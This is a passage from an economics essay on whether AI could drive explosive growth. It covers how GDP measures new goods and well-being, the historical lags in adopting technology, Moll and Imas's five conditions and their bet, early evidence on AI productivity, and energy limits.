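In Jones and Tonetti's equations, if capital's share of income is steady, output per person grows at the rate at which people improve, plus 1/(1−σ) times the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.3, growth of 10% requires machines to take over about 6.7% of those tasks every year, which halves the number left to people in about ten years. Growth of 30% requires about 21% a year, which halves the number every three and a half years. In private business, machines have historically taken over 1.7% a year, which halves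 the number in about 40 years. Even in the software and computer industries, the rate has been only a little over 4%.

A general AI could break with that record, because a single system might learn many tasks at once. Tadepalli's estimate of two-thirds a year for AI research is far faster than any of these rates. Jones replies that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to get from a robot race in the American desert in 2005 to limited service in some cities, even though driving is one task and engineers had enormous incentives to automate it. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but thinks most of AI's gains will come toward 2045 or later.

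## What GDP counts and what it misses

In the weak-link models, machines can make most goods almost free while total output barely grows. Part of that result comes from how economists add up different things, such as software and nursing. A forecast of 3% or 30% growth is therefore also a forecast of what statisticians will record, which misses some of the gains from new technology.

### How statisticians build a growth rate

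Statisticians can't add tonnes of steel to haircuts, so they measure real GDP growth by averaging the percentage growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by the good's share of total spending. For example, if a good accounts for 20% of spending, 1% more of it raises real GDP by 0.2% (Trammell, 2026, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*).

Spending shares change, so statisticians have to keep updating them. The Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates growth between two periods once with the earlier prices and once with the later ones, averages the two, and links the averages into a long series. Economists call this chain-weighting.

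Suppose an economy spends 10% of its income on computing and 90% on everything else. The quantity of computing grows 50% a year and the quantity of everything else grows 2%. The elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, so the price of computing falls faster than the quantity rises, and computing's share of spending shrinks.

| Year | Computing, multiple of start | Everything else, multiple of start | Computing's share of spending | GDP growth over the next year |
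|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 1.10 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 58 | 1.22 | 0.23% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 1.49 | 0.005% | 2.0% |

After ten years people have 58 times as much computing, but chain-weighted GDP has risen only 36%, or 3.1% a year. If statisticians had kept using the starting prices, they would report that output had risen almost sevenfold. Using year-ten prices, they would report a rise of 22%. The starting prices badly overstate the gain because they value every unit of computing as highly as when it was scarce. The chained figure is close to the truth here, since people are as well off as they would be with 35% more of both goods. The slow growth in measured GDP reflects the Baumol effect rather than a measurement error.

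### Quality and the price of light

Statisticians seldom observe quantities directly. They record what people spend, estimate how prices have changed, and divide one by the other. If spending on phones rises 10% and phone prices rise 2%, they conclude that the quantity bought, adjusted for quality, rose about 8%. The method works only if they can distinguish higher prices from better phones. BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* gives the example of the journey from Lisbon to Luanda, once made by sailing ship, then by steamer and now by air. If people willingly pay twice as much to fly, it makes little sense to record that the price of the journey has doubled.

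The Yale economist William Nordhaus studied lighting because the service has never changed, so he could compare a camp fire with a light bulb. He burned 9 kg of wood for three hours and measured the light with a meter. Then he filled a Roman lamp with sesame oil, and an eggcupful burned all day and gave a brighter light. Human Progress reports his estimates of how long people had to work for 1,000 lumen-hours, about what a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes.

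| Period | Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|
| Old Stone Age | 58 hours |
| 1800 | 5.4 hours |
| 1900 | 13 minutes |
| 1992 | 0.4 seconds |

Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, concluded that conventional price indices had overstated the growth in the price of light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600, or 3.6 to 3.9% a year over 192 years. According to *Seven centuries of energy services*, lighting in the United Kingdom in 2000 cost less than one three-thousandth of what it had in 1800. Each person used 6,500 times as much of it, while GDP per person was 15 times higher.

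Nordhaus suggested that wages and output may have grown far faster than official figures show. Lighting is an extreme case, though, and its share of spending limits its effect on GDP growth. For a good that makes up 1% of spending, an error of 3.7 percentage points a year changes GDP growth by less than 0.04 points. GDP growth would be badly wrong only if large errors affected a large share of what people buy.

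Statisticians have become better at accounting for quality. They can estimate how much buyers pay for each feature of a product and count extra features as extra quantity, a method called hedonic adjustment. Statistics offices were slow to apply it to smartphones. Britain's did so in 2011 and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in January 2018, according to *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023). In a Dutch university laboratory, the researchers offered people money to go without their phone's camera for a month. The median participant wanted €68, although such a camera costs only $20 to $35 to make. The researchers estimate that counting improvements in smartphones would add about 0.63 percentage points a year to welfare growth, or nearly a third of the 2% trend. This estimate is rough because the study had few participants, who were not a sample of any country's population.

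### New and free goods

A new good has no price in the year before it appears, so a price index has nothing to compare its first price with. Economists fill the gap with a reservation price, the price at which nobody would have bought it. If someone would have paid $300 for a first pair of wireless headphones and buys them for $100, the $200 difference is a gain that GDP misses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of online shopping from 2014 to 2017 in which about half of sales were of products that had not existed the year before. Many of these were presumably minor variations, but statisticians still face the problem often.

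When a new good is free, GDP records no consumer spending on it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, GDP-B (B for benefits). They find out what people would have to be paid to give up a free service and convert the answers into an addition to growth. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value* describes their largest experiment, in which they offered 2,885 American internet users between $1 and $1,000 to stay off Facebook for a month. They told participants that they would carry out the choice of one person in 200 and monitor that person's use of the site, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. The median price was $42.17 a month, or about $506 a year. Between 2003 and 2017, Facebook added $231 billion to $1,013 billion to American welfare, which is 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points of growth a year.

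Some economists object that GDP already includes the advertising that pays for free services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that advertisers pay based on the number of viewers, not how much those viewers benefit, and that Wikipedia carries no advertising. GDP can even move in the wrong direction. When WhatsApp replaced paid text messages, spending on texting fell, and GDP did not count the free messages.

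The amount people would have to be paid to leave a network while others stay may also overstate what the network is worth. A person who leaves WhatsApp loses touch with friends who stay, whereas friends who all left together could arrange something else. In the Dutch laboratory, the median price for giving up WhatsApp was €536 a month, with a margin of error from €270 to €1,141, and the median for Twitter was zero. These answers show that free services are worth a good deal to people, but they vary too widely to establish how much.

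A more cautious approach counts free content without valuing everything consumers gain from it. In *Measuring the "Free" Digital Economy within the GDP and Productivity Accounts*, this approach raises measured American growth by 0.07 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2005 and by 0.01 from 1929 to 1995.

### Unpaid work and environmental damage

GDP counts a restaurant meal but not the same meal cooked at home. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) repeats the best-known example, in which a man marries his maid, she keeps doing the same work, and GDP falls by the amount of her wages. This omission has probably made past growth look faster than it was, because some of the increase came from families buying meals and childcare that women had previously provided without pay. The United States publishes a separate account of household production, but headline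 GDP excludes it.

AI could move work out of the market and into the home. If a family buys a robot that cooks and cleans, GDP includes the robot once and none of the meals. If the family also stops going to restaurants and dismisses its cleaner, GDP may fall even though the family lives better. The same applies to someone who drafts a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer.

Environmental damage mostly makes GDP overstate how well off people are. A country that fells a forest adds the timber to its GDP and subtracts nothing for the lost trees, and if smoke from a power station makes people ill, GDP counts both the electricity and the medical treatment. Some alternative indices, such as the genuine progress indicator, subtract estimates of such damage. As Trammell explains, economists can in principle put a price on clean air or good weather by asking how much people would pay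 to keep it. The answers vary widely, however. An economy that doubled its machines every few years could damage its environment quickly, and GDP would count the machines' output without subtracting the damage.

### Whether mismeasurement explains the productivity slowdown

American output per hour grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Some economists think the gaps in what GDP counts make this slowdown look larger than it was, because smartphones and social networks spread during the slower years.

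In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2017) tested whether uncounted benefits could explain the slowdown. In an earlier working paper, he calculated that American GDP in 2015 would have been $2.7 trillion, or 15%, higher without it. If mismeasurement explains the whole gap, the average American was enjoying $8,400 a year of uncounted benefits that had not existed in 2004. He later updated the figures to about $3 trillion and $9,200. Benefits that statisticians already missed before 2004 don't help explain the slowdown, because they would have made earlier growth look too low as well.

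He made four comparisons. First, he compared countries. Productivity growth fell in 29 of the 30 with data, by an average of 1.2 points a year, and the fall was no larger where more households had broadband or where the technology industry was bigger. Second, he collected estimates of what consumers gain from internet access. Four studies put the gain at between $17 billion and $132 billion a year. A fifth, which valued the hours people spend online, found an increase of $842 billion since 2004 even with generous assumptions, less than a third of the missing output.

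The third comparison looked at the industries that make computers, software and digital services. Their real output grew 1.6-fold between 2004 and 2015, but it would have had to grow almost fivefold to account for the missing $2.7 trillion. The last comparison used a second measure of GDP, which adds up incomes instead of spending. If companies were paying workers to make things they gave away, total income should have risen above total spending. It did, by 0.4% of GDP a year, but the gap opened in 1998, when productivity was growing fast. It also came from high profits, while labour income fell.

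No single comparison is conclusive, as Syverson acknowledges. The share of households with broadband is a crude measure of how much a country gains from smartphones. The later estimate of 0.63 points a year for smartphones, if it held for the whole population, would cover about two-fifths of the 1.5-point slowdown, a larger share than anything Syverson had to consider. But the inventions of earlier decades also brought uncounted benefits. Mismeasurement may well explain part of the slowdown. To explain most of it, the errors would have had to grow enormously just as the slowdown began, and the weak productivity growth in manufacturing that Charles Jones points to is evidence against that.

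### Faster progress with slower measured growth

Better data could in principle close most of these gaps. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that it could not fix a deeper problem with GDP. Growth weighted by spending shares tracks well-being reliably only if everybody has the same tastes and divides a large budget in the same proportions as a small one. In practice, those proportions change as people get richer. A starving person spends most of their money on food, while a billionaire spends almost none on it.

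In Trammell's example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once there are enough quartets to matter, their quantity grows 1% a year. People can get only so much enjoyment from food in a day, and the same is true of music. As food becomes plentiful, they spend more of their income on quartets, so GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. When the two goods each take half of spending, growth is 3%. GDP ends up lower than if nobody had invented quartets, even though people have the same amount of food, and music as well. If quartets then disappeared, GDP would fall further, although people would have the same food as if quartets had never been invented.

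Trammell gives two reasons why a world that invents more kinds of goods might record slower growth. Researchers have to spread their effort over more products, so each product improves more slowly. New goods also start out expensive and scarce, and producers who learn by doing improve them slowly at first. This doesn't always hold, since semiconductors are a recent invention and their quantity has grown far faster than that of most old goods.

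In a second model, measured growth stays constant despite explosive technological progress. Each good gets cheaper at an accelerating rate until it becomes free. Before then, people start shifting their spending to goods that are still scarce, so a good takes up almost none of their budget by the time its quantity explodes. Books work somewhat like this. Anyone can have unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but readers spend their money on new books. GDP in the model grows forever at 400% per unit of time, where the unit is the time it takes for everything people now buy to become free. The model does not specify how long that takes, but if it takes 200 years, growth is a steady 2% a year. Trammell tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain steady growth at the frontier since the demographic transition, because growth since then has come mainly from new kinds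 of goods.

He thinks that if robots could do everything, including building robots, GDP growth could eventually be millions of times higher than today's, since octopuses, which also reproduce themselves, can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. But he gives a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or human company, holds growth back before its rate has risen much more than tenfold. Adding the chance that shifting tastes do the same, he puts even odds on growth peaking at no more than ten times today's rate. For the world economy, that is 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth. These are one economist's guesses, and he describes his uncertainty as huge.

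A forecaster who expects AI to transform daily life can therefore expect GDP to grow by 5% without contradiction. The weak-link economists reach a similar growth rate for a different reason. In their models, slow tasks limit how much people get. In Trammell's examples, people get far more, but GDP captures little of the gain.

### When GDP rises faster than welfare

GDP can also grow much faster than living standards. American output rose more than 15% each year from 1941 to 1943, and much of the increase was weapons. In an economy of self-reproducing machines, part of the extra output is more machines. If households there raised their saving from 20% of output to 50%, their consumption would drop by 37.5%. With output growing 10% a year, consumption would take about five years to return to its earlier level.

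GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. Suppose an American company builds a data centre, spending $40 million on domestic construction and power equipment and $60 million on imported servers. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so American GDP rises by $40 million. The other $60 million is counted in the GDP of the countries that made the servers, so gross world product rises by the full $100 million. If an American firm designed the chips and had a foreign factory make them, its profit on the sale normally counts towards American GDP.

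Data centre spending adds to growth only when it rises from one year to the next. American GDP is about $30 trillion, so one percentage point of growth is $300 billion. If imports make up 60% of the cost, data centre spending has to rise by $750 billion in a year to add one point, and by at least as much the year after to keep growth at the higher rate. The sums that technology companies announce are therefore a poor guide to growth until imports and the previous year's spending are subtracted.

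GDP also does not subtract depreciation. If chips lose 30% of their value each year, a company with $100 billion of chips must buy $30 billion of new ones annually to keep the total value constant, and GDP includes those purchases. Net domestic product, which subtracts depreciation, is a better guide when equipment loses value this fast.

GDP counts AI companies' work differently depending on who uses it and whether they pay. Statisticians count the pay of software developers who build systems for their own firm as investment. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption. A law firm's subscription is a cost of producing legal advice, so it shows up only in the value of that advice. GDP leaves out free use by households.

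### Measuring well-being through the value of life

GDP is still useful for ordinary comparisons. Countries with higher GDP per person are almost always better places to live, and a country is usually better off in decades when its GDP is higher. Where GDP misleads, economists can add what it omits. In *Welfare across Countries and Time*, Jones and Klenow combined consumption with life expectancy, leisure and inequality. In an early version of their index, France's consumption was 66% of the American level but its welfare was 97%, because the French lived longer, worked less and had more equal incomes.

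An index of this kind still starts from real consumption, so it has the string-quartet problem too. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) propose a measure that needs no price index. It relies on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,370 for an additional one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they accept $13.7 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million as its value of a statistical life.

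People who enjoy life more should pay more to keep it. They will also pay more simply because they are rich and an additional dollar means little to them, so Trammell and Jones have to separate the two effects. The value of life equals lifetime well-being divided by the value of an additional dollar. Economists can infer how fast the value of a dollar falls from interest rates, because people who save at a rate i despite an impatience of ρ must expect a dollar to matter less to them later. The growth rate of lifetime well-being is then

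growth of the value of life + ρ − i

From 1940 to 2024, the value of life in the United States rose 6.0% a year in current dollars, while interest rates averaged 4.7%. If people discount future well-being at 1% a year, these figures imply that well-being grew 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold. Another way of estimating the value of life gives a fivefold increase, according to the slides of March 2026. The conventional method, which applies a formula with diminishing returns to consumption growth, gives only about a doubling. Trammell and Jones attribute the difference largely to new and better goods. For example, Nathan Rothschild was enormously wealthy but died of an infection in 1836, and more of the goods available then would not have saved him.

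The result is fragile, as they acknowledge. An error of one percentage point in any of the three inputs changes the estimated growth of well-being by one point a year. If the right interest rate is four points above the rate on short-term government debt, well-being has fallen by more than half since 1940. Their main estimate also implies that well-being has fallen 0.5% a year since 1980, making Americans about a fifth worse off now than they were then, which is hard to believe. Part of the estimated decline may come from joining census-based estimates up to 1980 to an official figure for 2024.

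Very fast growth would make well-being harder to measure. In the economy of machine workers described earlier, savers earned 35% a year. At that interest rate, the value of life would have to rise 34% a year just to keep well-being constant, and any improvement would be a small difference between two large numbers.

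## How quickly a new technology raises output

A new technology raises output only once firms have bought it, learned what it is good for and changed how they work, so even perfect statistics would show no gain before then. These steps often take longer than inventing the technology did, and how long they take has a large effect on the growth rate. The table shows how much a given gain adds to annual growth if it arrives evenly over different periods.

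| Eventual effect on output | Over 40 years | Over 20 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% higher | 0.35 points a year | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 50% higher | 1.0 points | 2.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Ten times as high | 5.9 points | 12 points | 26 points |

Two people can therefore agree exactly on what AI will be able to do and how rich it will eventually make a country, yet make growth forecasts that differ more than fourfold.

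### Electric motors and computers

Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 there was little sign that electricity had made American business more efficient, according to History News Network. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian David (1990) attributed the delay to how factories worked. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts and belts on several floors, and machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. When owners first switched to electricity, they often replaced the steam engine with a big motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little more than fuel.

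The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. A factory could then spread over a single floor, with the machines in the order the work required, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually meant a new building, and many owners had old ones that were usable for decades more. David estimated that electric motors supplied under 5% of factory power in 1900, and it took roughly another twenty years for them to supply half. In the 1920s, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew about 5 points a year faster than in the decade before. David attributed about half of that acceleration to the spread of motors. Manufacturing was perhaps a quarter of the economy, so the motors would have added roughly 0.6 points to national growth, four decades after the first power stations opened.

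David wrote about electricity to explain why computers had been slow to raise productivity. In 1987 Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Businesses had been buying computers since the 1950s, but productivity growth did not pick up until 1995, and it slowed again after about 2004. If output per hour grows for a decade at the boom's 2.8% a year instead of the earlier 1.6%, it ends up about 12% higher. Noahpinion's *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* attributes part of this gain to the internet, because firms used it to reorganise their supply chains and find customers and workers. It also cites the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction, made well into the boom, that the internet would matter no more than the fax machine.

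Electricity and computers are well-known examples partly because their gains came late, so they may exaggerate the usual delay. In 2010, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. That average includes many poor countries. Recent inventions were adopted much sooner, with lags of under 20 years for personal computers and mobile phones.

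This adoption lag is only the time until a country begins to use a technology. For AI that delay has almost vanished, since a chatbot released in California can be available in most of the world the same day. But factories began using electric motors fairly early, and most of their forty-year delay was spent rebuilding. The shrinking lags that Comin and Hobijn found don't show whether firms now rebuild any faster.

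### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm around a new technology can lower its measured productivity before raising it. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sells 100 units of output a year. It takes ten of them off their usual work to redesign the business. That year the firm sells 90 units and still pays 100 people, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten employees produced a better way of working, but statisticians didn't count it as output. The next year all 100 return to ordinary work and the firm sells 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28% that year, although it is only 15% above where it started.

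*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows that when a general-purpose technology arrives, an economy's measured productivity can dip and then climb past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. Early on, official figures understate productivity growth because they leave out much of the investment in new processes and skills. Later they overstate it because they treat the returns on that investment as improvements in technology that required no investment.

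American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure when the investments that accompanied computer hardware and software are included. In an earlier version of the paper, the gap at the end of 2004 was already 11.3%. The gap therefore widened by only about 0.3 points a year while productivity growth was slow, so the J-curve for computers explains a small part of the slowdown after 2004. That fits Syverson's own earlier finding that mismeasurement could not explain most of the slowdown.

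The theory is easy to misuse, because anyone disappointed by a technology's results can claim that the economy is still in the dip. Supporting that claim requires evidence that firms are spending heavily on reorganisation, which is hard to observe. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred it partly from share prices. If investors value a firm at far more than its buildings and equipment would cost to replace, the firm probably owns something valuable that its accounts leave out. During a stock market boom, though, researchers using this method could mistake investors' optimism for hidden investment.

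### Five conditions for double-digit growth

In their September 2026 essay, Moll and Imas apply this kind of reasoning to AI. Imas is a professor at the University of Chicago and Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind. They think the explosion in capabilities predicted by AI developers is already happening. They also accept that double-digit growth is possible in theory, since a standard Solow model in which machines replace workers can produce explosive growth with ordinary-looking parameter values.

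Their doubt is about timing. They think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline, while describing the uncertainty as enormous. Even the baseline is ambitious. Over 15 years it makes output 1.8 to 2.1 times as high, compared with 1.35 times at 2%, so AI would add between a third and a half to the size of the economy. That means matching or beating America's best peacetime decade since the war, for half as long again. They argue that double-digit growth needs five things to happen together:

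1. Machines take over work quickly, and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines now make.
3. Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

Adoption lags mainly affect the speed of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, 10% growth requires machines to take over the remaining human tasks about four times as fast as they have in American business.

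The condition about spending is the Baumol effect from the buyer's point of view. Moll and Imas list several things that could take a growing share of people's income, including scarce physical inputs, "messy jobs" that machines cannot easily take over completely, and relational goods. In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, an interview with Patel, Imas defines relational goods as those whose value depends partly on a person having been involved. A ballet danced by robots, for example, would be a different product. Patel doubts that people serving one another could ever be a large part of an economy in which machines build the factories and do the research. But if Imas is right, the share of spending that goes to human services would grow as everything else became cheaper, so today's share is a poor guide to the future one.

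A shortage of buyers would slow growth most if wages fell before the owners of machines started spending their gains. Firms that expect weak sales will not build the data centres and robot factories that fast growth requires, even if the technology is ready.

Cyber incidents look like the weakest of the five obstacles. An attack that cost 5% of GDP would be a catastrophe, but it would lower output once, and growth would be faster than usual during the recovery. Attacks could hold growth below 10% for a decade only if they kept coming or if fear of them made firms reluctant to connect AI systems to payrolls, power grids and factories.

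Sufficiently cheap machine workers would allow very fast growth without any new ideas, so automated research may not be necessary. Research matters for lowering their price in time, but human researchers might manage that.

Moll and Imas require all five conditions at once, so their argument seems stronger because the list is long. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding and the five were independent, the chance of all five would be only 17%. If they always held or failed together, it would be 70%. The actual relationship is somewhere between these cases, since AI good enough to automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere and help defend against attacks. The condition about buyers is the least likely to follow from better AI, because it depends on who receives the income.

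### A bet on 15%

Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out terms agreed on the social network X in mid-August. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on the same side, and Andrew Ho staked $100,000 against each of them.

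The comparison with the previous peak excludes recoveries. In the second quarter of 2021, American GDP was about 12% higher than a year earlier, when much of the country had been locked down, but only slightly above its level in late 2019. The terms also count only human beings in the population, because GDP per person would fall if statisticians ever began counting AI systems as people.

At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20%. Moll and Ho presumably think the chance is lower, and their opponents presumably think it is higher. The 20% is only a rough guide to either side's beliefs, because money is worth less to people in a world that has suddenly become rich. MacAskill has agreed that any winnings will go to charity, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

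The bet tests a narrower claim than the essay makes. Moll would still win if American output per person grew 12% a year from 2030, or if growth reached 20% in 2036, even though either outcome would prove him and Imas wrong about double-digit growth. A win for the fast-growth side would be much more informative, since it would refute almost every mainstream forecast.

### Replies to the argument from delay

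Aschenbrenner answers the idea that firms must reorganise by imagining AI systems that work as "drop-in" remote workers, which a company could take on much like new staff, without redesigning anything. Moll and Imas reject the comparison between AI and a million new workers dropped into the economy. A million workers would also be far too few to accelerate growth sharply. Erdil and Besiroglu count about 180 million workers in the United States, so raising growth from 2% to 10% through extra labour would take the equivalent of 14 million more workers in the first year, with enough equipment for all of them, and a larger number each year after that. Firms have never absorbed new workers at anything like that rate, even people who already knew how offices work.

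New firms might avoid the problem. A business founded today can organise itself around AI from the start, as the builders of single-floor factories did with electric motors, and it has no old building to write off. But it still has to find customers, obtain licences and take business from established competitors. With electricity, replacing old factories with new ones was a large part of the delay.

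In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu replies that countries catching up with the frontier have often grown at double-digit rates. AI could put a frontier economy in a similar position, with a large stock of capability that firms have not yet applied. But South Korean managers in the 1970s could study and copy a working Japanese shipyard, while nobody has yet run an AI-based hospital that others could imitate.

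Models in which investors look ahead can also produce faster change. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) describe GATE, an Epoch AI model that combines AI development, automation and the wider economy. In the model, growth surges more easily than they had expected, and the prospective gains would justify far more investment than companies were making. This partly meets the condition about investment, provided that investors expect the gains and can collect them.

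In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the most direct case for fast change. They argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, though unevenly, and that an "industrial explosion" could follow as machines take over physical production. Before the new technology could raise GDP, firms would still have to adopt it, build what it requires and get regulatory approval, so the argument also depends on AI removing those delays.

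Moll and Imas suggest reasons why AI insiders expect so much of the technology. People who see their own work transformed may assume the rest of the economy is changing just as fast, and some may be influenced by their interests or by the elegance of growth theory. Economists could be making the opposite mistake, since they have spent their careers studying an economy that grew 2% a year. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups remained far apart even when given an incentive to find common ground. It suggests that they differ more in their starting beliefs than in their views on AI. If so, several years of clear data would probably move either side more than arguments will.

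### What the figures show so far

AI has clearly raised spending. Whether it has raised productivity is much less certain, and GDP growth alone does not distinguish the two effects. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate that building data centres has by itself raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying stock market boom brings the total to 0.6%, which is less than four months of growth at 2% a year.

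Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, warns that if the stock market gains disappeared, much of the extra output could disappear too. By the Fed's estimate, the economy was also already at full employment, so part of the extra demand pushes up interest rates and holds back other investment, such as housing. His simulation leaves out any effect of AI on productivity. He believes a small effect is beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Wolfers (2026), in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, published in late November, had not yet seen a productivity boom either.

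Official estimates put growth in American output per hour at more than 2% in both 2024 and 2025, compared with an average of 1.6% since 2007. The timing fits poorly with AI as the cause, although AI might produce this kind of improvement. Early in 2024, only about 5% of firms told the Census Bureau they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. By autumn 2025 the share was about 10%. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and the figure rose to nearly a fifth by the end of the year, so much of the apparent jump came from the change in wording. The survey also counts a firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI the same as one where a single employee drafts letters with a chatbot.

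Only part of the time saved on a task becomes extra output. Suppose that writing code takes a quarter of the work of releasing software, and AI makes it four times as fast. The other three-quarters take as long as before, so the whole job takes 81% of the original time, and a team can release about 23% more. Workers may also spend the saved time on checking the AI's work or on unnecessary work.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers from 2023 and 2024 to official employment records. Workers in occupations exposed to AI who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but their earnings and recorded hours had not detectably changed. The records don't measure output directly, and the surveys predate today's coding agents, which do far more of a job unaided. The study is therefore better evidence that time savings are only loosely connected to wider gains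 than of how large either is today.

Official figures may miss some of AI's contribution to growth. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (Epoch AI, August 2026) estimates that American GDP growth has been understated by about 0.3 points because the statistics miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. Nvidia has its chips made abroad, which makes the American part of their value hard to trace. Epoch AI thinks the gap could reach 2 points by 2028, enough to hide a speed-up in growth from 3% to 5%. The missing income comes from selling chips, however, so counting it would not show whether the firms that bought them had become more productive.

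A new technology's effect on productivity could be too small to detect at this stage. If workers in a fifth of the economy saved 3% of their time and used all of it to produce more, GDP would rise by 0.6%. Over three years, that would add 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary revisions to the data.

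## Energy, materials and the limits to growth

Even a firm that has finished reorganising around AI needs electricity, buildings and metal. Physical resources could limit the size of the economy, for example because only so much sunlight reaches Earth. They could also limit how fast the economy grows, for example because builders can finish only so many power stations in a year. Most writing about "limits to growth" concerns the limit on size, but a sharp acceleration would reach the limit on speed first.

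A distant ceiling hardly slows growth. In the standard equation for growth towards a maximum, the growth rate is

r × (1 − Y/M)

where r is the rate without any ceiling, Y is output and M is the largest possible output. An economy at a thousandth of its maximum grows at 99.9% of the unconstrained rate, and one at an eighth still grows at 87.5% of it. Nearly all the slowing comes in the last three doublings.

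### Energy intensity and decoupling

Energy intensity is the energy an economy uses per unit of real GDP. The United States uses about 10^20 joules a year, according to *Economic Growth Limits*, and produces about $30 trillion of output. Each dollar of output therefore takes about 3.3 megajoules, the energy in a tenth of a litre of petrol. Energy use grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus the rate at which energy intensity falls.

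Economists speak of relative decoupling when energy use grows more slowly than output, and of absolute decoupling when energy use falls while output rises. They use the same terms for emissions. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* that world output grew 3.1% that year and energy use 1.3%, which is relative decoupling. Energy intensity fell by nearly 2%, about its average annual decline in the 2010s, after several years of falling 1.3% a year.

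Carbon dioxide emissions from energy rose 0.4% in 2025, to a record 38.4 billion tonnes, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). The Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4% fall this year, which would be absolute decoupling if the world economy grows as forecast. Emissions had risen 0.9% a year over the previous decade. Part of the fall comes from the war in Iran, which cut oil consumption, and one of the researchers expects emissions to rebound when the oil shock ends (Gulf News, *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables*, 2026).

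A single country can seem to decouple by importing steel that it used to make. World totals don't have this problem, so they are the better test. Emissions could fall to zero while energy use kept rising, because solar and nuclear power stations emit no carbon dioxide as they run. Energy use cannot fall to zero, so energy is the harder constraint.

If output grows 3% a year, energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, must fall about 3% a year to keep energy use constant. At a climate summit in 2023, governments set a goal of a 4% annual decline by 2030, but the IEA's *Global progress on energy efficiency picks up in 2025* reports that the world is well short of that. If output grew 30% a year, energy intensity would have to fall 23% a year.

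### How many doublings are left on Earth

In *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 article in *Nature Physics*, the physicist Thomas Murphy assumes that energy use grows 2.3% a year. That is close to the historical rate and amounts to about a tenfold rise in a century. According to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026), the world used 655 exajoules of energy in 2025. That is an average of 21 terawatts. Sunlight brings about 174,000 terawatts to the top of the atmosphere, so energy use would have to double 13 times, to 8,400 times its 2025 level, to match it.

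Heat would cause trouble sooner. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can only lose by radiating it into space, and a planet has to be warmer to radiate more. Murphy estimates the surface temperature in kelvin as

T = ((S + p) / 4k)^(1/4) + 33

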